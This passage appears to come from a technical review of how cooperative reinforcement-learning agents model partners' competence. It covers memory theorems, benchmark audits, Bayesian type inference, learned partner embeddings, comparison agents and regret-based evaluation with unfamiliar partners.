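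Regret here is measured against a policy that suits the partner from the first step, so whatever the agent loses while learning about its partner counts as regret. Yamin and colleagues trained agents to walk down a corridor to a fork and then go up or down, as instructed. In half of the episodes the up and down controls were swapped, and nothing in the corridor showed which episodes these were. When agents first arrived at the fork, a probe could not predict from their internal states whether the controls were swapped (48% accuracy). After they had tried one arm and come back, the probe's accuracy was 97% to 100% for agents with memory and 50% for an agent without. On a first visit, an agent's memory could not differ between the two sets of controls, so by the theorem no agent could be close to the best policy under both. Likewise, in a kitchen, the decision that reveals a partner model must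 come after the partner has had a chance to work.

The gap in success rates between the agents with and without memory exaggerates how much memory helps. The agent without memory reached the right end in 19% of episodes, and one that could look back three steps did so in 88%. But any agent that picked an arm and stuck to it would have been right half the time. The memoryless agent did worse because the two control schemes had taught it conflicting lessons, which left it wavering at the fork. The recurrent agents succeeded in 75% and 78% of episodes. Having to infer the controls was not the only reason they fell short, since a recurrent agent that was told about the controls also got 78%.

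### How little the memory may contain

The theorem shows that the agent must remember something that distinguishes its partners, but that information may be very crude. In the two-type example, two agents that don't estimate competence in any interesting sense still have memories that differ between the types. The difference is 0.6 for a win-stay, lose-shift agent and 1, the largest possible, for an agent that recognises each training partner by its walk.

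At the fork, a single step into one arm settles the question, so a memory of one event is all that anybody needs. A task for studying competence should make single events less informative. Suppose each type of partner succeeds with probability $p$ at the job that suits it and $1-p$ at the other. A fixed assignment earns 0.5, an oracle earns $p$, and win-stay, lose-shift earns $1 - 2p + 2p^2$ from the second assignment on. Its share of the oracle's advantage is

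$$\frac{(1 - 2p + 2p^2) - 0.5}{p - 0.5} = 2p - 1.$$

When $p$ is 0.8, this shortcut captures 60% of the possible gain from knowing the partner. When $p$ is 0.6, it captures only 20%, and only agents that keep a longer record can get the rest. But lowering $p$ also reduces the total gain from 0.30 to 0.10 per assignment, and an agent needs to see many more outcomes to achieve it.

A second theorem by Yamin and colleagues describes when memory must contain more. If an agent can estimate how well it would do on a range of additional goals, each of which amounts to predicting the next step, then its memory must contain enough information to predict approximately how the situation will change after any action. An agent whose only goal is to deliver soup faces no such range of goals, so the theorem does not imply that its memory contains more information about the partner's behaviour than its own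 choices require.

For the same reason, the better-known *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) does not settle the matter. It proves that anyone with access to a sufficiently capable agent can reconstruct its environment by giving it goals and watching what it does. To find out how often an action leads to a certain outcome, the observer offers the agent a choice of two goals: the outcome should occur at most $k$ times in $n$ attempts, or more than $k$ times. The agent's first move reveals which goal it is pursuing and therefore which it treats as easier. The value of $k$ at which its choice flips, divided by $n$, estimates the probability of the outcome.

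The error in the estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

where $P$ is the true probability, $n$ is now the largest number of successive subgoals the agent can handle, and $\delta$ is how far its success rate may fall below the best possible, as a fraction. For an outcome with a probability of 0.8 and a perfect agent that can handle 101 subgoals, the error is at most about 0.06.

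The theorem applies to an agent with many goals in one environment that it can see completely, whereas the agent in the kitchen has one goal and many partners whose skill it cannot see. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimizes only for immediate results need not contain a model, and they stress that their main theorem establishes that a model exists, not that the agent plans with it.

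*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. But the goals in the extension refer to the true state of the world, including parts the agent cannot observe. Cifuentes points out that if goals refer only to observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. An agent rewarded for soup can see which soups are delivered but not how skilled its partner is, so the extension does not guarantee that the agent has a model of its partner.

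### Teams that never had to look at each other

Partners that train together can remove the need to model each other. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2025) demonstrated this with a game that appears to depend only on predicting other players. On each turn, four agents each choose an action and guess what the others are choosing. Each agent can see what two neighbours did on the previous turn, and all four share a reward for accurate guesses.

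Agents with memory scored 9.97 and agents without memory 9.59. The researchers then trained agents that received no observations, which scored between 8.9 and 9.3. All the teams had settled into fixed patterns of action, so every agent was easy to predict. When the researchers replaced two members of each team with partners who followed a different fixed pattern, scores fell to between 4.0 and 4.8, and agents that received observations did hardly better than those that did not.

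Then they trained new agents with two of these fixed partners from the start. The partners repeated a cycle of actions, but began each episode at a random point in it. Recurrent agents now learned to work out where their partners were in the cycle, memoryless agents did worse, and agents without observations failed. The learning method and networks were the same as before, so it was the random starting point that made the agents track their partners. The agents learned to track a partner's place in a sequence, which changes from step to step, rather than a lasting trait. To get an agent to track competence, a researcher would have to randomise competence in the same way.

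### An audit of 37 scenarios

The same group later checked how often the field's standard games require memory or attention to teammates. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained teams in 37 scenarios and applied six diagnostics to the results.

Five of the six use mutual information, $I(X; Y)$, the amount by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Four of these five use the conditional form, $I(X; Y \mid Z)$, which is the reduction when $Z$ is already known. In the formulas, $i$ and $j$ are two agents, $O$ is an observation, $A$ is an action, $\tau$ is an agent's record of past observations and actions, and $\bar{\tau}$ is that record plus the current observation. $H$ is the hidden state, or a window of recent observations if the agent has no memory, and $T$ is the episode length.

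| Diagnostic | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Memory–reactive gap | $J(\pi_{\text{RNN}}) - J(\pi_{\text{FF}})$ | How much more recurrent teams score than memoryless ones |
| History–action relevance | $I(H_t^i; A_t^i \mid O_t^i)$ | How far an agent's history helps to predict its action, beyond what it observes now |
| Observation–action relevance | $I(O_t^i; A_t^i)$ | How far the present observation predicts the action |
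| Private information flow | $I(\bar{\tau}_t^i; A_t^j \mid \bar{\tau}_t^j)$ | How far one agent's information helps to predict another's action, beyond that other agent's own information |
| Action–action coupling | $I(A_t^i; A_t^j \mid O_t^i, O_t^j)$ | How far two agents' simultaneous actions go together, beyond what they both observe |
| Directed action information | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} I(\tau_{t-1}^i; A_t^j \mid \tau_{t-1}^j)$ | How far one agent's past helps to predict another's next action |

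The researchers divided each of the five information measures by the uncertainty left to explain in the action, so that it runs from 0 to 1. Such estimates tend to be above zero even when there is no dependence, so the researchers also calculated a baseline by shuffling the order of each agent's actions within every episode, which destroys any real dependence. They counted a dependence as present if the original value exceeded the average of the shuffled ones. They counted memory as a benefit only if the recurrent teams also scored significantly higher over ten paired training runs.

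| Games | Scenarios | Memory raises the score | Teammate's information predicts actions | Simultaneous coupling | Influence over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle games (MPE) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| StarCraft-style combat, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| StarCraft-style combat, redesigned maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Robot bodies under divided control | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
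| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| All | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

History helped to predict the agents' actions in all 37 scenarios, but memory measurably raised the score in only 16. A researcher studying partner models therefore can't conclude that a task requires memory just because memory affects an agent's behaviour.

The rule for counting a dependence as present was lenient, because even with no real dependence, an estimate would exceed the average of the shuffled ones about half the time. Tessera and colleagues also took the highest value over all agents and up to four combinations of network and training method, which makes a false positive even more likely. Their findings that a dependence is absent are therefore more reliable than their findings that one is present, and the figure of 37 out of 37 may be somewhat inflated.

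Recurrent teams outscored memoryless teams in none of the five Overcooked layouts, but this result is less clear-cut than it seems. They matched the memoryless teams in two layouts and scored lower in the other three, by 36, 40 and 220 points. A recurrent agent could in principle ignore its memory and do just as well, so a loss of 220 points, or eleven soups, must come from difficulty in training. Such difficulty might also hide a small benefit of memory.

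More importantly, the teams trained and played with the same teammates throughout, and every agent can see the whole of the standard kitchen, so the agents had nothing to find out about their partners. The audit therefore doesn't count against studies that add partners of unequal skill, and it gives them a useful control. If memory doesn't help in the standard kitchen but clearly helps once partners differ in skill, it is probably helping agents deal with those differences.

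None of the six diagnostics detects a partner model by itself. Private information flow, for instance, would be high if one agent knew a secret that affected what the other did, even if the secret had nothing to do with competence. Tessera and colleagues also caution that the measures show statistical dependence, not causation, and that they describe what these training methods produced rather than what the games require in principle.

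### The redesigned kitchen

Gessler and colleagues concluded that the original Overcooked mostly tests whether agents can handle unfamiliar situations, so they built OvercookedV2 to make partners matter. In the new version, each cook sees only the area around it. There are several recipes, and only a cook near the indicator can see which one to make. Cooks can also start in random positions.

The changes depend on one another. With a fixed start and no randomness, a team can learn one sequence of moves and ignore what it sees, so a narrow view would make no difference. A random recipe for each episode prevents this. A narrow view alone also hides little if a cook can infer the missing facts from what it still sees, so the recipe has to be something only a teammate knows.

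The new layouts were difficult. In one of them, cooks have to agree on signals during the game, using only feedback about whether a delivery was correct. Agents trained by self-play scored 145 with their own partner and −81 with a stranger. Scores can be negative because wrong deliveries lose points. Training from varied starting positions, which had greatly improved play with strangers in the old kitchens, raised the score with strangers only to −55.

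In another layout, Demo Cook Simple, a cook can infer the recipe from the ingredients its partner picks up. Varied starts raised the score with strangers from 36 to 112, so unfamiliar situations still explained much of the problem. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses the same layout to test agents that are told where their partner's attention is. They get this information only for the area they can see themselves, because it could otherwise reveal the recipe.

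In the audit, however, none of the eleven OvercookedV2 layouts showed a benefit from memory, even though a teammate's information helped to predict actions in nine. One likely reason is that agents that train together can leave messages where their partners can keep seeing them. Gessler and colleagues observed self-play agents putting an ingredient on the middle counter to tell their partner the recipe, which the partner doesn't need to remember while the ingredient is there.

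OvercookedV2 is a good example of a task that hides a fact the team needs, but that fact is about the order, not the partner. Two partners who have seen the same recipe and fetch the same onion give the ego agent the same information about the order, even if one is twice as fast. To study competence, a researcher has to hide a trait of the partner instead.

### A design checklist

1. Vary the partners. Give them different strengths, in roughly equal numbers, and draw a new partner at random for each episode. Keep the strengths independent of the layout, the starting position and the way the partner moves, or the agent can use any of these as a label.
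2. Hide the trait. The ego agent should receive no name, number or speed setting for its partner, and should be able to learn about the partner's skill only from the work it does.
3. Make a decision depend on it. There should be a common situation in which the best actions with two partners have no overlap and a wrong choice is costly. Control over who does which job is an obvious way to create one, and Mon-Williams and colleagues found that this kind of control was the condition for partner modelling in their kitchen.
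4. Remove visible cues. Unserved soups on a counter can tell a memoryless agent that its partner is slow. To check for leaks, train a classifier to guess the partner's trait from single observations at the moment of decision. It should do no better than chance.
5. Allow time to learn, and make single outcomes unreliable. The partner has to do some work before the important decision, and one success or failure should be weak evidence. Otherwise an agent that remembers only the last outcome will do almost as well as one that keeps a record.

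## Comparison agents from opponent modelling and ad hoc teamwork

Suppose an agent scores 180 in a kitchen designed this way. That score is hard to interpret on its own, because an agent known to track its partners might score 185 or 260 in the same kitchen, and one known to be unable to track them might score 175 or 90. A tester needs both kinds of agent for comparison.

Agents without a partner model are easy to make by removing their memory or training them with only one partner. Agents that certainly have a partner model mostly come from ad hoc teamwork and opponent modelling, where designers build the model in. The designers either give the agent a list of possible partners and a rule for working out which one it has met, or train part of its network to predict the other agent.

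### Inferring the partner's type

In type-based inference, the designer prepares $K$ candidate partner policies, called types, and trains a best response to each. During play, the agent keeps a probability $p_t(k)$ for each type and updates it by Bayes' rule:

$$p_{t+1}(k) = \frac{p_t(k)\,L_k}{\sum_j p_t(j)\,L_j},$$

where $L_k$ is the probability of the latest observation if the partner is of type $k$.

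Suppose three candidates differ only in pace. At each step, the fast, medium and slow candidates act with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and otherwise stand still. The agent starts with a probability of one third for each. On the first step its partner stands still, which the candidates would do with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. Dividing these by their sum gives the agent's new probabilities for the candidates, 0.07, 0.36 and 0.57. On the next step the partner acts. Multiplying the agent's probabilities by 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 and rescaling gives 0.18, 0.50 and 0.32.

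The agent then mixes the best responses in these proportions: $\pi_t(a) = \sum_k p_t(k)\,\pi^k(a)$. If the soup should be served by the partner when the partner is fast or medium, and by the agent when the partner is slow, the agent sends this partner to the hatch with probability 0.68. This mixture may not earn the highest reward, but it suits a comparison agent because the tester can read the number that determines its behaviour.

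According to *RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025), the earliest papers on ad hoc teamwork, by Stone and Kraus and by Barrett and Stone, took the team and its task as known and studied only how the newcomer should act. In 2017 Barrett and colleagues published PLASTIC, which identifies known teams, but only if the agent can see the whole environment and everything its teammates do. A later method needed only partial observations, but it calculated the likelihoods from hand-built tables. The largest environment it was tested in had about 4,800 states, and computing the best responses took up to 12 hours.

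RecBayes replaces the tables with a recurrent classifier. The researchers let an agent practise with each known team, labelled the recordings with the team's identity, and trained the classifier to predict that label from the agent's observations and actions. The classifier's output replaces $p_t(k)$. They tested RecBayes with a procedure that Stone and colleagues proposed in 2010, in which the tester times an established team, replaces one member with the new agent and times the team again.

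The tests used two grid games. In predator-prey the team hunts down prey. In level-based foraging, each agent and each food item has a level, and agents can pick up an item only if their levels add up to at least the item's. In some tests the agent had to work out its team's strategy, such as heading for the nearest target. In others it had to work out the task, meaning which side of the target each member should approach from. These are some of the average numbers of steps to finish:

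| Game and unknown | Original teammate | Oracle agent | RecBayes | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, small grid, team | 8.6 | 7.7 | 8.9 | 86 |
| Foraging, large grid, team | 11.5 | 15.7 | 19.3 | 230 |
| Predator-prey, large grid, team | 42.2 | 31.8 | 32.7 | 271 |
| Predator-prey, large grid, task | 12.1 | 17.5 | 78.7 | 458 |

The difference between RecBayes and the oracle estimates how much performance RecBayes loses by having to infer. The difference is small when the team is unknown. In the last row, RecBayes takes more than four times as long as the oracle but still has a normalised score of 0.85, because the scale runs from random actions (0) to the original teammate (1) and random actions are so slow. Those episodes also varied widely in length, so a few very long ones may account for much of the average.

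An agent's level in the foraging game is a kind of competence, but here nearby agents can see it, so they don't need to infer it. RecBayes instead infers which known team it has joined. It is a carefully built version of the rule that recognises a memorised partner and produces the matching reply. To use such an agent as a standard for modelling competence, a tester would have to supply types that differ only in competence.

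### When the true partner is not on the list

Bayes' rule divides probability among the listed candidates even if none of them is correct. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) examines this relation between beliefs and truth.

Take the same three candidates, and a partner who acts on 90% of steps when serving but only 20% when preparing. Over 40 steps, half on each job, this partner would typically act 22 times. The odds in favour of the medium candidate over the slow one are then

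$$\left(\frac{0.5}{0.2}\right)^{22}\left(\frac{0.5}{0.8}\right)^{18} \approx 120{,}000,$$

and those over the fast one are higher still. The agent is practically certain of a description that is wrong about both jobs, and more evidence makes it more certain. How much this costs depends on the decision. If the agent only has to choose whether to start another soup, the medium candidate may call for the same choice as the real partner. If it assigns the jobs, it has no reason to prefer serving, where this partner excels.

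A designer can catch the error by checking whether the top-ranked candidate fits the partner's behaviour at all. This partner acted on about 18 of its 20 serving steps, and a medium partner would act on that many only about once in 5,000 attempts.

Another remedy is to keep the agent from becoming too certain. The system in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) learns its candidates from recordings of many agents. A network trained to predict an agent's next few actions compresses each recording into an embedding, a short list of numbers. The researchers group the embeddings into clusters and treat each cluster as a type. At every step, the system lowers each cluster's weight according to how poorly it predicted the partner's action. With a learning rate of 1, this is Bayes' rule. The system then takes a small share $\alpha$ of the total weight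 and spreads it equally across the $K$ clusters, so no cluster's weight falls below $\alpha/K$. With three clusters and $\alpha = 0.03$, the odds against any cluster cannot exceed 99 to 1, so the system can recover quickly if the partner changes. In an ablation that removed this sharing step, the agent failed to adjust when the partner changed halfway through the episode, and it earned less reward.

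The paper states that with an entirely new partner, the system does no worse than the best response to the closest known strategy. But the theorem behind this claim bounds errors in predicting the partner's actions. It bounds lost reward only if the cluster that best predicts the partner also supplies the most suitable response, which would not be the case in the example above.

The researchers also compared the system with a single agent trained on the same population without explicit inference. When both had trained with partners rewarded for different habits, the system scored 842 against 470 in an open kitchen with 12 held-out partners, and 648 against 640 in a ring-shaped one. In Forced Coordination, where neither cook can serve a dish alone, the system lost by 57 to 79, and it also lost there with the other two training populations. The researchers suspect that many of the partners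 it generated for its own training were too unhelpful to teach it much.

### Learning a model of the other agent

A designer can let a network form its own summary of the other agent instead of listing types. Methods differ in what shapes this summary, and therefore in what a researcher can conclude from it.

Reward alone can be enough to train an opponent model. In *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016) added an "opponent network" to an agent that estimates each action's expected reward. The opponent network received hand-made statistics, such as how often the opponent had made each kind of move and how often the agent had lost the ball to it. In the basic version, the whole system learned only from errors in its reward estimates, so the opponent network's embedding did not have to predict anything about the opponent. In other versions,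 it also had to predict the opponent's next action or type.

The test was a two-player football game on a small grid. The opponent randomly chose either to attack or to defend for the whole game, and a goal was worth one point.

| Agent | Reward against an attacker | Reward against a defender |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only with attackers | 0.897 | 0.480 |
| Trained only with defenders | −0.272 | 0.504 |
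| Trained with both, no opponent network | 0.811 | 0.498 |
| Trained with both, opponent network | 0.875 | 0.493 |
| Trained with both, opponent network that weights several experts | 0.870 | 0.486 |

The agents trained with only one kind of opponent show roughly how well an agent could do if it knew which kind it was facing. Training with both kinds lowered the reward against attackers for the agent without an opponent network, and adding the network recovered about 70% of that loss. Against defenders, the agent without the network had lost almost no reward. Predicting the opponent's actions raised the average reward of the simpler version of the network from 0.660 to 0.672, but lowered the average for the version with experts from 0.675 to 0.664. The agent without an opponent network averaged 0.616, so most of the improvement did not depend on predicting the opponent.

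An agent can also use its own policy to model the other agent. In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018), the policy takes two goals as inputs, the agent's own and its current guess at the other's. After seeing the other agent move, the agent runs the same policy from the other's position and adjusts its guess to make that move more probable. It makes ten of these small adjustments per step during play, while the network's weights are trained only on reward.

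One of their tests was a cooperative game on a grid with four coins in each of three colours. Each agent has a target colour that the other cannot see, and takes ten steps. The team's reward is the sum of the squares of the numbers of coins collected in the two target colours, minus the square of the number collected in the third. Collecting only the coins in the two target colours, and all of them, would earn $16 + 16 = 32$, while collecting every coin would earn $16 + 16 - 16 = 16$. An agent that ignores its partner can still safely collect its own colour. Knowing the partner's colour mainly increases the number of useful coins within reach.

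The method earned more reward than an agent with no model of its partner, and more than two agents that learned to predict the partner's next action. One of these two differed from the agent with no model only in having an extra output layer and the prediction loss, so learning to predict actions did not by itself produce the whole benefit. An oracle agent provided an upper limit for comparison. But the method assumes that a partner acts as the agent itself would with the same goal. A partner who wanted red coins but moved clumsily might seem to want blue ones, so the method could mistake low competence for a different goal.

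Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, separated lasting traits from passing states. One network reads an agent's past episodes and produces a "character" embedding, and another combines this with the current episode to produce a "mental state" embedding. A third uses both to predict what the agent will do next, and all three are trained together. The character embedding could well encode competence, since an agent that served slowly in past episodes will probably be slow again. However, the system only observes and does not act, so even perfect predictions would have no use until someone connected it to a policy.

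Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2021), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made that connection. In their method, LIAM, a recurrent encoder turns the ego agent's own observations and actions into an embedding $z_t$. A decoder then tries to reconstruct what the partner is seeing and doing at that moment. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big[\big(\hat{o}(z_t) - o_t^{\text{partner}}\big)^2 - \log \hat{\pi}\big(a_t^{\text{partner}} \mid z_t\big)\Big],$$

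where $H$ is the length of the episode, $\hat{o}$ is the reconstructed observation and $\hat{\pi}$ gives the predicted probability of the partner's action. The policy receives $z_t$ as an extra input, but reward does not train the encoder. After training, the researchers discard the decoder, so the agent no longer needs access to the partner's data.

The LIAM paper compares LIAM with an agent that always received the partner's real observations and actions, and with a recurrent agent that had no explicit model of the partner. In all three games, LIAM's scores were closer to the fully informed agent's than to the recurrent agent's. But LIAM was tested with the same ten partner policies per game that it had trained with, so the scores don't show how it would do with an unfamiliar partner.

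In one game, two agents have to reach landmarks of their own colour, but each sees only the other's colour and has to rely on messages to learn its own. After ten steps, a decoder could recover the agent's own colour and its partner's current action from the embedding with over 90% accuracy. In one episode, the decoder wrongly indicated blue for a red agent at step 7, and the agent set off for the blue landmark. After further messages, the decoded colour changed and the agent turned towards the correct landmark. The match between the decoding error and the agent's mistake is consistent with the agent using the information in the embedding. However, this is only one episode, and the information concerned the agent's own colour rather than a trait of its partner.

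### Newer methods

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) questions whether a single agent trained with many partners learns to adapt to them. It may instead settle for one policy that does tolerably with everybody. The paper illustrates this with a 16-round game. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four signals. Bob either guesses the number, scoring 1 if right and −1 if wrong, or passes for 0, and then learns the answer. Each Alice has her own code for turning numbers into signals.

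If all 24 possible codes are equally likely, a Bob who never learns the code should always pass and will score 0. A Bob who learns it gives up about three rounds and scores about 13. Bob therefore gains a lot from remembering earlier signals, but he needs them to learn Alice's convention rather than her competence. Ni and colleagues found that an agent trained with a few Alices did about as well as their method, but fell behind as the number of Alices grew.

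The method groups training partners by how well they play with one another, trains a specialist for each group, and then infers which group a new partner belongs to. In seven Overcooked kitchens with held-out partners, it matched or beat the single agent in six when the cooks could see everything, and in all seven when they couldn't. Removing either the grouping or the inference lowered the scores, which suggests that both contribute. However, the agent still only chooses among a few pre-trained policies.

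Another open question is what an embedding should predict. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) found that no single target worked in every environment. LIAM did well in a small poker game but struggled in more complex ones. A method that predicts future states did well in foraging, where everything is visible, but scored lower than an agent with no opponent model in one version of predator-prey. Their system, MIX, trains four encoders to predict the opponent's actions, its observations, future states and the ego agent's future rewards, and learns from reward how much weight to give each. It matched or beat the other methods in nearly all the tests.

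### Partners that expose weaknesses

A training population may contain no partner with whom a shortcut fails badly. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, search for such partners automatically. They freeze the ego agent and train a new partner $\rho$ to maximise the ego agent's regret,

$$J(\mathrm{BR}(\rho), \rho) - J(\pi, \rho),$$

where $J(\mathrm{BR}(\rho), \rho)$ is the team's reward when the ego agent plays a best response. They then add the partner to a collection, train the ego agent with partners drawn from the whole collection, and repeat.

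Regret has a loophole. A partner can raise it by behaving well with its best response and ruining the game in situations that come up only with the ego agent. The ego agent can learn little from such a partner, because nothing it does in those situations earns a reward. ROTATE therefore also rewards the partner for the score its best response could still achieve from every situation visited in training, including those reached with the ego agent. If this extra term has total weight $\Lambda$, Wang and colleagues prove that the average of this score is at least

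$$\frac{\Lambda}{\Lambda + 2}R_{\max} + \frac{2}{\Lambda + 2}R_{\min}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the highest average that any partner could reach with its best response, and $R_{\min}$ is the lowest that any partner could produce with the ego agent. A weight of 2 guarantees at least the midpoint between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, and a weight of 6 guarantees at least three quarters of the way from $R_{\min}$ to $R_{\max}$.

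One test used a five-round game in which two players score by matching each other's choice, but either can choose an action that subtracts a point and ends the game. Partners trained on regret from the start of the game chose that action almost with certainty in over a third of the 341 possible situations, while partners trained with ROTATE almost never chose it.

ROTATE had the highest average score with unfamiliar partners in foraging and in four of the five Overcooked kitchens. The exception was Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can work alone. Dropping earlier partners from the collection lowered ROTATE's scores in every game except Asymmetric Advantages.

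ROTATE changes whom the agent trains with, so its success does not show that the agent models its partners. A single robust policy could also have low regret if the game lets one policy work well with every partner. ROTATE's search for high-regret partners may be more useful for testing a finished agent. If that agent follows the pot rule, the search should find a partner who prepares quickly but can hardly serve, because a best response to that partner would earn far more than the rule does. A partner who could do nothing would produce no regret, since no agent could do better with them.

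### What the higher scores establish

Successfully training an embedding to predict the partner makes information about the partner decodable from it, but doesn't ensure that the agent uses that information. This is especially clear in LIAM, where the encoder learns only from the prediction loss and would hold the same kind of information even if the policy ignored it.

Higher scores suggest that the policy uses something in the embedding, but not necessarily the partner's traits. In LIAM's version of foraging, the ego agent sees only four squares in each direction, while its partner sees the whole grid. Learning to reconstruct the partner's view therefore partly involves learning to track the food, which could raise the score even if all partners behaved identically.

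The improvement may also have causes unrelated to partners. The opponent network in He and colleagues' study added 50 hidden units. LIAM learns from the partner's observations and actions, a much richer signal than the occasional reward given to the agent it is compared with. MIX has four recurrent encoders, while the agent without a model in the same study had no memory, so the difference between them includes any benefit from memory alone.

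Defenders of explicit models can answer some of this with their ablations. Papoudakis and colleagues trained a version of LIAM that kept the same kind of encoder and decoder but reconstructed the ego agent's own action and next observation instead of the partner's. It scored lowest of the seven versions they compared, so LIAM's advantage cannot be explained by the additional network or by having just any prediction task. Another comparison agent used the partner's data in training but only learned to match the two agents' records of the same moment. It also did worse than LIAM, so access to the partner's data was not enough to match LIAM's performance.

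To control for capacity, Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues replaced MIX's four encoders with a single encoder that had as many parameters as the four combined, and trained it on all four prediction tasks. The single encoder scored lower than MIX in the foraging game where they tested it. This is good evidence that combining separate encoders helps. It is weaker evidence about whether modelling an opponent helps, because the single encoder modelled the opponent too.

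These replies make it likely that predicting the other agent contributes to the scores in those games, but they do not show that the useful part of the prediction concerns a lasting trait of that agent, let alone its competence.

A component for modelling partners does not always improve an agent either. The predator-prey result and the losses that *JaxAHT* reported in Hanabi are two examples. In a third, *Into the Minds of the Chefs* (Ruhdorfer, 2023) trained Overcooked agents by self-play to predict their partner's next action, goal or network activity. The agents became better at the game but tended to do worse with other partners, probably because they had learned to predict only copies of themselves. Adding the same prediction tasks to training with a varied population improved results on several tests. A tester should therefore check that an explicit modeller beats a memoryless agent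 before using the modeller as a standard.

### A set of comparison agents

The comparison agents should have networks of similar size to the agent under test and the same amount of training. They should also train with the same population of partners, except for the agent that is meant to know only one partner. Otherwise, differences in score will also reflect differences in network size, amount of training and training partners.

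With an explicit modeller, a tester can also swap partner embeddings between episodes and change nothing else, so that the policy acts on information about a different partner. If the score stays the same whichever partner the embedding came from, the policy was not using it. If the score falls only when the two partners differ in competence, the useful information is probably about competence rather than identity. The swapped embeddings should come from the same point in an episode and a similar kitchen state, because an embedding may also contain information about the pots.

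The two-type example, with success probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, illustrates the results to expect. The table shows success rates at the fourth assignment.

| Comparison agent | What it has to go on | Expected success | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | The partner's true type | 0.80 | The cost of having to find out |
| Explicit modeller | A built-in estimate of the type, from three outcomes | 0.74 | How much an agent known to model its partner can gain from the same experience |
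| Memoryless | The present situation | 0.50 | The value of everything remembered, whether or not it concerns the partner |
| Single-partner | Habits learned with type 1 only | 0.80 with type 1, 0.20 with type 2 | What a fixed reply earns, and what it costs with the wrong partner |
| Shuffled embedding, same type | An estimate formed with another partner of the same type | 0.74 | Whether anything about the individual matters beyond its type |
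| Shuffled embedding, other type | An estimate formed with a partner of the other type | 0.26 | Whether the policy acts on the estimate |

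## Testing behaviour with unfamiliar partners

Testing with held-out partners can expose an agent that has only memorised a reply to each training partner. But an agent can also do well with unfamiliar partners without learning anything about them, so testers need more evidence than an average score with new partners.

### Choosing the held-out partners

The tester can hold out partners by trait value, keeping the program that controls the training partners but giving it values that never came up in training. If the training partners succeeded at serving 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, the tester might add partners who succeed 50% and 95% of the time. New combinations of traits are often more revealing than new values. If every good server in training was bad at preparing, the agent may have learned a single scale from "preparer" to "server", in which case it will misjudge a partner who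 is good at both.

A tester can also hold out a whole policy family, for example by training the agent with partners trained by reinforcement learning and testing it with hand-coded ones. The new partners will probably lack the habits that revealed a training partner's skill, such as the way it walked. But they also differ from the training partners in many ways besides competence. An agent may fail with them because it has no partner model, or because they led it into situations it had never seen, as happened in the kitchens that Gessler and colleagues studied. Testing new trait values first makes sense because a failure there has fewer possible causes.

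*JaxAHT* supplies evaluation partners for Overcooked, Hanabi and the foraging game. Some are hand-written, some are trained with reinforcement learning, and some, for Overcooked and foraging, come from recordings of people playing. The library's benchmark study used a separate set of validation partners to choose settings such as the learning rate. Choosing these settings by the agent's score with the evaluation partners would fit the agent to partners that are supposed to be new to it.

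The evaluation partners must also require different best responses. *JaxAHT* checks this by training a separate agent with each partner, then pairing every agent with every partner. Agents mostly scored higher with the partner they had trained with than with the others, so most partners required a distinct best response. There were exceptions, especially among partners that had learned by the same method.

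Even this check can mislead, since an agent trained with one partner may fail with another just because it is brittle. In the game with Alice, Bob and the light bulbs, every Bob failed with other Alices, although one policy would have worked with every Alice. A tester can guard against this by training a memoryless agent with all the evaluation partners at once. If it performs nearly as well with each partner as the best response to that partner, the partners don't need different responses.

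### Regret instead of raw return

Suppose a strong partner succeeds at preparing 90% of the time and at serving 70% of the time, while a weak partner succeeds 40% and 10% of the time. An agent that sends the strong partner to serve and the weak one to prepare scores 0.7 per assignment with the strong partner and 0.4 with the weak one. Its raw score is higher with the strong partner, but it handles the weak one better, because it loses 0.2 per assignment by not sending the strong partner to prepare and loses nothing with the weak one.

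Regret makes this visible, and a tester can calculate it separately for each stretch of play with a partner.

*Towards Few-shot Coordination* (2023) adds up an agent's regret over a series of Hanabi games with each unfamiliar partner and calls the total "adaptation regret". Regret is the difference between the best score achievable with that partner and the agent's score. If it were measured from 25, the highest score in Hanabi, the partners with whom nobody can do well would dominate the result.

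The best response is usually unknown, so researchers have to estimate it. *JaxAHT* trains an agent with each partner for 10 million steps, then takes the highest score that any of these agents achieves with that partner. Agents trained with many partners sometimes beat this estimate, probably because some partners are hard to learn from when they are the only training partner. The library's developers therefore raised their estimates to match. Such an estimate can be too low but is unlikely to be too high, so an agent's true regret may be larger than its measured regret.

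### Robustness and improvement

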